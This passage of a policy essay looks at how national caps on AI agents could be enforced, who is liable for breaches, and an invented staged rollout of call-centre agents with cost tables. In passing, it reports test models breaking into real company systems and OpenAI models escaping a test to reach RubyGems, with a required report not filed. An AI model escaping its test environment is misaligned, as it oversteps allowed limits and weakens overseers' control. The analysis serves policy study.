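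Lending is easier to police than data centres, because every loan has a legal lender who expects to be repaid and keeps records to prove the debt. If the law counts loans by ultimate owner, a bank gains nothing by splitting agents into smaller groups.

#### Downloadable models

Anyone can copy an open-weight model, and no developer can switch off the copies. American companies already use such models widely. In a report of 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees found that start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the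 Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

The House report shows that a cap enforced only through Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would miss many ordinary deployers, though the deployers it describes had no cap to evade. Some run open models on rented computers, where the cloud provider still has records. A bank could avoid leaving those records by buying one server, but an inspector could still compare the bank's loans with its payroll. If three loan officers supposedly decided 5,000 applications in an eight-hour day, each had about 17 seconds per application.

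This works for licensed businesses with premises, staff and accounts, but not for fraudsters who run agents at home or unlicensed advisers who answer customers under false names. Some of them will keep evading a national cap whatever the regulator does, and a ban on new downloads would not remove the copies people already have.

#### Computers abroad

American export controls on chips are the best recent evidence on how hard it is to control computers in other countries. The government began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could rent or buy computing power elsewhere. Quartz (2026) reported on whether companies with operations in places like Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's latest chips through overseas subsidiaries without the necessary licences. In guidance dated 31 May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026)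 told exporters to keep seeking licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

The new rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with Chinese parents. Data centres that already provide such compute have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also covers later changes of use. It extends licence requirements for the chips themselves to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

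The rule can probably narrow this route for companies that need very large amounts of compute. American officials have leverage over foreign data centres because so many of those centres depend on chips covered by American export law. A country without that leverage couldn't copy the rule. The United States took four years to get this far, and the rule depends on what exporters know about their customers' customers.

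The threshold is far too high for everyday agents. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of these chips. At ten agents per chip, as in the earlier data-centre calculation, 760 chips could run about 7,600 agents continuously. Agents could handle all of a medium-sized country's lending with about seven chips.

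A lending regulator could regulate loans regardless of where the computers are. A bank licensed in Ohio would have to count an Ohio borrower's application whether the bank's agent ran in Columbus or Kuala Lumpur. A lender with no local licence is harder to reach, but the government could forbid banks to process its payments, as the United States did with illegal online gambling in 2006. Services that involve no licence and little money, such as an offshore agent that writes legal letters, would mostly escape these controls.

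#### Internal deployment

A developer that uses agents for its own research can run them on its own chips and has no customers who might complain. An outsider might notice the electricity use but couldn't tell whether the chips were training a model, serving the public or running 100,000 research agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and describes a review before internal use, monitoring of that use and controls that can block some actions. The report is useful, but the company decides what to put in it.

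This is still one of the easier routes to restrict, because only a few companies have both leading models and enough chips to run large research fleets. Permanent inspectors would be feasible at ten companies, though not at 10,000 banks. The inspectors would need a legal right to see chip allocations and job logs.

### Who answers for a breach

British regulators have been clear that a company cannot blame its AI agent. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the authorities for competition, finance, data protection and communications, addressed the issue in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a March discussion paper that does not set policy. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, no British regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement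 of 30 October, sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents, on the principle that autonomy does not reduce the duties of the company that deploys an agent.

When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain on 24 November, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) stated that agents must follow the same consumer law as any other product. Meta had already made its terms fairer after several weeks of discussion with the CMA, which was possible because Meta had told the regulator about its plans. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the regulators' complaint to ministers that contact with companies "has not been consistently early or open". A staged permit would require companies to talk to the regulator before launching.

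Under the British principle, a bank is responsible if its agent starts 50 copies of itself overnight and exceeds the bank's allowance, even if no employee chose this. To apply the principle, the regulator must first divide the national cap into an allowance for each bank. If the law only limits agents to deciding 60% of a country's loans, and agents at ten banks together decide 65%, no single bank has broken it.

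How companies share responsibility is less settled. Digital Watch describes what the DRCF calls the "many hands" problem, in which a model's developer, the company that builds a system on it and the deployer all contribute to the same harm. According to Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*, an advisory council of the Association for Computing Machinery found no case law on which of them is liable. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees the largest gaps in the liability of model developers. A scale rule can avoid part of this uncertainty by giving each company its own duty. The bank would have to stay within its allowance, the cloud provider would have to keep honest records, and the developer would have to provide a working off-switch.

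The EU has stronger formal powers, but the incidents of 2026 raised doubts about when it can use them. Since August, its AI Office has been able to ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the European Commission believes it has "everything in place". The Commission holds that a developer's duties last from the start of a large training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replies that the AI Act is product legislation, built around placing something on the market. It is unclear how the powers apply when a model still in testing breaks into a real company's systems, as models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all did.

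The powers also depend on the Commission finding out about incidents. It admitted that OpenAI had not filed a required report about one in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and experts. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a developer could get around a recall by saying it has shut down one model and is now using another.

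The Commission's advisers are less satisfied than its spokespeople. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that the Commission's scientific and ethics groups issued a rare joint statement on 16 November, arguing that traditional safeguards are no longer enough. The groups want independent capacity to evaluate models and stronger oversight of deployments that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse.

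Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, a recall is a poor tool for enforcing a cap. It would remove a model from hospitals and software companies to stop banks from using it too much. A banking supervisor's power to cut one lender's allowance from 10,000 decisions a day to 5,000 would be easier to use.

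## A worked example: expanding customer-service agents in stages

This case and its numbers are invented, except for numbers attributed to a named source. A country has 200,000 call-centre workers, who answer 2 billion calls a year, or 10,000 each. Companies want AI agents to answer nearly all of these calls. The legislature will accept up to 90%, but it doesn't want companies to dismiss 180,000 people at once or callers to get worse service.

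### The rule

The ethical grounds for limiting the AI agents are avoiding forced job loss and protecting callers. The measure of scale is the share of calls that the agents handle from start to finish without a person. Each call is weighted by the minutes an employee would normally need for it, so agents with a 10% share do about 10% of the work.

The legislature sets the 90% maximum, and a regulator approves each step. After a short trial, agents may take over the calls of employees who left by choice in the previous quarter. Companies don't hire replacements for those employees, and nobody has to be dismissed. Employees and callers can force a public review by collecting signatures.

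| Stage | Agents' share | Evidence due before the next stage | What sends agents back to their previous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 1% for a quarter | No more than 1 serious error per 100,000 calls, and payroll records from every call centre | More errors than that |
| Early | Up to 25% | The same, plus departures, repeat calls and callers' ratings | A company dismisses more than 1% of its call-centre staff in a quarter |
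| Middle | 25% to 50% | The same, plus a drill in which employees handle every urgent call for a day | Employees fail the drill |
| Late | 50% to 90% | The same, plus a vote of the legislature to continue | Callers who ask for a person wait more than five minutes on average |

A serious error might be sending a refund to a stranger or cutting off the wrong household's electricity.

Reversing the first quarter's expansion would require hiring 15,000 employees. McKinsey's *Boosting contact center performance through employee engagement* puts the cost of each new hire at $10,000 to $20,000, so hiring them all would cost $150 million to $300 million. AI could at least shorten the training. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied support staff who received suggested replies from an AI system. New employees with this help were resolving about 2.5 issues an hour after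 two months, a rate that took those without it eight to ten months to reach.

### Why better agents would not speed this up

Suppose agents make a serious error in one of every 200,000 calls, and employees in one of every 20,000. Over the trial's 5 million calls, the agents would make about 25 serious errors, half the 50 that the standard allows. If errors were the only concern and the regulator allowed tenfold steps, agents could handle 10% of calls in the second quarter and 90% in the third.

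The employment condition makes expansion much slower. If 30% of employees leave each year, about 7.5% of those remaining leave each quarter. If the company hires no replacements, the human share of calls after *n* quarters is 0.925ⁿ.

| Quarters after the trial | Human share of calls | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73% | 146,000 |
| 9 | 50% | 99,000 |
| 20 | 21% | 42,000 |
| 30 | 10% | 20,000 |

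The human share halves in about nine quarters, and agents reach a 90% share after about seven and a half years. The schedule would be the same for an agent that never made a mistake. If the number of calls grew by 4% a year, the human share would halve in about eight quarters, because agents could take the extra calls without displacing anybody.

### Which turnover figure to use

A turnover rate of 30% is realistic for a single employer. ContactBabel's *The 2025 US Contact Center Decision-Makers' Guide* (2025) reports an average of 30% for American call centres in 2024, and a range of 27% to 42% since 2008. The British average is 23%, according to ContactBabel's *Is Agent Attrition Costing You Millions Annually?* In a survey cited in Enterprise Connect's *Contact Center Tech Keeps Improving. So Why do Agents Keep Leaving?*, more than four in ten organisations reported turnover above 50%.

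But these figures include people who leave one call centre for another. If every company stops hiring, many of them will stay in their jobs, and the national workforce will shrink only as people leave the occupation.

For the American economy, the Bureau of Labor Statistics compares 66.1 million departures from jobs with 18.9 million departures from occupations. The Indeed Hiring Lab found that about two thirds of people who moved to a new job also changed occupational category. At that rate, 30% job turnover would mean about 20% occupational turnover.

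A direct estimate for customer service is lower still, at roughly 11% of workers leaving each year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* projects 289,500 openings a year from 2025 to 2035, all to replace people who leave the occupation, while total employment falls by 5%. Adding the jobs that are not refilled brings departures to about 300,000 a year, from an occupation that WageDex's *Career Outlook* puts at 2.8 million in 2024.

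| Turnover figure | Leave each quarter | Human share halves in | Agents reach 90% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, high-turnover employers | 12.5% | 5 quarters | 4 years |
| 30%, average American employer | 7.5% | 9 quarters | 7 years |
| 23%, average British employer | 5.75% | 12 quarters | 10 years |
| 20%, after Indeed's adjustment | 5% | 14 quarters | 11 years |
| 11%, leaving the occupation | 2.75% | 25 quarters | 21 years |

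The 11% figure is the best guide to a national freeze on hiring, and using it raises the estimated delay from seven years to 21. A designer who used the turnover rate from a pilot at one company would badly underestimate the wait.

Turnover would also fall during the freeze, because the people most likely to leave go first. Suppose half the employees leave at 50% a year and the other half at 10%. The average is still 30%, but the human share takes 11 quarters to halve, and the agents' share takes about 16 years to reach 90%. AI assistance could slow departures further, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it made employees more likely to stay.

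The regulator should therefore base each step on the departures it observes. However, a company could then get more agents by making its employees miserable enough to resign, for example by giving them unpopular shifts. To prevent this, the regulator could count departures above the company's turnover before the gate only if the company paid those employees to leave and they were free to refuse.

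### Call-centre employment so far

Real call centres have shrunk much more slowly than this rule would allow. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

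Ordinary departures would produce a 5.3% fall in less than one quarter at 30% turnover, and in about two quarters even at 11%. So the decline could have happened without dismissals, although an average can hide the closure of whole call centres. A gate like this would have restricted few companies so far. It would restrict more if agents cut service costs as quickly as some employers hope. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

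Contact centres and related business services in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, 2026). *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that the industry's association credits AI with helping. But like the American job figures, the total doesn't isolate AI's effect, since companies might have hired more people without it. Jobs could also be declining worldwide even as they grow in the Philippines, if work is moving there from richer countries.

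The gate protects employees from dismissal, but it does not help those who leave by choice find better jobs. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call-centre workers who changed jobs went to other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher.

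### What callers might notice

An error test can miss a decline in service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. For 17 days, 302 employees answered non-standard requests themselves and supervised an agent that handled standard ones by text chat. Another 345 employees handled all requests without the agent.

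On the standard requests, chats were 16.8% shorter and customers contacted the company again about as often as before, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Customers rated chats that the agent finished alone 0.86 points lower than similar chats with a person, even though they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Wang and colleagues think the agent's way of communicating probably caused the lower ratings.

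Late handovers were worse. When software passed an already frustrated customer to an employee, the chat took 41% longer than a comparable chat handled by a person, the rating was 0.93 points lower and the rate of repeat contacts was six percentage points higher. The employees also made less effort, perhaps because they thought they couldn't win the customer back. They did better when they decided for themselves to step in earlier.

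The experiment used 2024 models that were suitable for less than 10% of chats, so today's agents may well do better. It still supports tracking ratings and repeat calls as well as errors, and letting callers ask for a person at the start. The companies in the invented case could also cite its finding that employees with an agent got slightly better ratings, by 0.09 points, on the requests they still handled themselves.

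### Running the case badly

**Calls relabelled as assisted.** After a year, a company reports that agents handle 20% of its calls and employees handle the rest with AI assistance. In fact, each employee watches a screen while agents finish dozens of "assisted" calls. Such a label could easily mislead at Taobao, where a human supervised every chat the agent handled, but no person took over in 35% of them.

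The number of calls per paid employee hour would reveal this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that real assistance raised issues resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by 36% for the least skilled employees. If a company's calls per paid hour have tripled, assistance is unlikely to be the reason.

AI that only assists employees also weakens the rule. If employees handle 15% more calls with its help, 13% fewer of them can do the same work. That is 26,000 fewer people in this country, even though none of the extra calls count as handled by an agent. At 30% turnover, it would take nearly two quarters for that many employees to leave. The regulator should subtract the hours saved by assistance from the next step.

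The saving would probably shrink as the workforce shrank, because a hiring freeze leaves only experienced people, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no gain in speed for employees with more than a year's experience. In another Alibaba experiment, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), AI assistance made the top group of employees about 9% slower to respond, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes.

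A company can keep its agents below the limit, dismiss its employees at home and send the calls still handled by people to another country. AI may make this easier. Fortune (2026) cites earlier research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. The economist Emma Harrington thinks something similar may now be happening with trade in labour.

The regulator would detect the move by comparing domestic payroll with the human share of calls. After four quarters, employees should be handling 73% of calls, which takes about 146,000 people. If payrolls list only 110,000, either the remaining employees have become much more productive or people abroad are doing the work of 36,000. Calls per employee hour would help distinguish the two. The rule could then count calls newly sent abroad together with the AI agents' calls. The Straits Times describes broader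 American proposals to discourage offshoring, including a Keep Call Centers in America bill, and warns that even the prospect of restrictions could make clients postpone expansion in the Philippines. A legislature that protects its own employees this way should admit that workers there, who also have livelihoods, bear part of the burden.

Suppose the regulator fails to approve the second step on time. Under the usual default, agents stay at their present share, but employees keep leaving. If another 7.5% leave and are not replaced, each remaining employee has about 8% more work. American call-centre employees are idle for 12.2% of their time, according to the 2025 ContactBabel guide. The extra work would reduce this to about 5%, and callers would soon wait much longer.

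The average time to answer would show the problem, and the number of days since the company submitted a complete file would show who was responsible. A better default here is to let agents that have met the error standard cover for departing staff provisionally. Keeping agents at their current scale is a safe default for lending, where the bank still has its loan officers, but not for customer service, where the human workforce is shrinking by design.

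### The cost of waiting

An inbound call costs an American company $7.20 on average, according to ContactBabel's *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers' Guide* (2026). *Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a range of $2 to $10 for human calls and forecasts that AI calls will cost pennies. If a call handled by an AI agent costs 20 cents, having an employee answer it instead costs about $7 more.

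At 30% turnover, people handle about 4.1 billion more calls under the gate than they would if 90% of calls moved to agents immediately after the trial. This costs about $28 billion, or $158,000 for each of the 180,000 jobs that would otherwise have been lost at once.

The harm the gate prevents may be smaller. American customer-service representatives earn a median of $21.53 an hour, or about $45,000 for a full-time year. Someone who spends half a year out of work and then earns 10% less for five years loses about $45,000. For 180,000 people, that is $8.1 billion. Dividing the $8.1 billion by the number of extra calls handled by humans gives the saving per call at which the gate costs as much as the harm it prevents.

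| Turnover | Extra calls answered by people | Cost at $7 a call | Break-even saving per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 billion | $16 billion | $3.50 |
| 30% | 4.1 billion | $28 billion | $2.00 |
| 11% | 11.8 billion | $82 billion | $0.70 |

In purely financial terms, then, the gate costs more than it saves at $7 a call. A reasonable person would drop it if the government could be trusted to pay the dismissed employees at least what they lost. Someone who doubts that the payments would arrive, or who values work for more than its wage, could still keep it. With 180,000 people looking for work at once, finding a job might also take far longer than half a year. If each person lost $160,000 instead of $45,000, the gate would roughly break even at 30% turnover, though not at 11%.

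These costs apply only if companies would switch immediately without the gate. If adoption would take five years anyway, the gate costs less and also prevents less harm. It would cost almost nothing at the pace of adoption Revelio Labs has measured so far.

The gate would also harm callers. The average American caller waits 74 seconds for an answer, according to the 2026 guide. If agents answered at once, the gate would make callers wait about 84 million more hours over its lifetime at 30% turnover. Valued at the median wage above, this time adds only $1.8 billion to the gate's cost. Errors matter more, because at the assumed error rates employees would make about 183,000 serious errors that agents would have avoided, roughly one for every job protected. Medical and emergency lines should therefore be exempt from the gate as soon as agents prove safer there.

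For the remaining calls, companies could expand faster by paying employees who agree to leave. Replacing one employee saves a company about $70,000 a year, so it could offer each one $60,000 and recover the money in about ten months. If all 180,000 accepted, the payments would total $10.8 billion, well below the cost of waiting. Some employees would hold out for more, and the last ones could ask for a lot. The offers would also test the estimate that a dismissal costs an employee $45,000. If few people accepted $60,000, that estimate would probably be too low.
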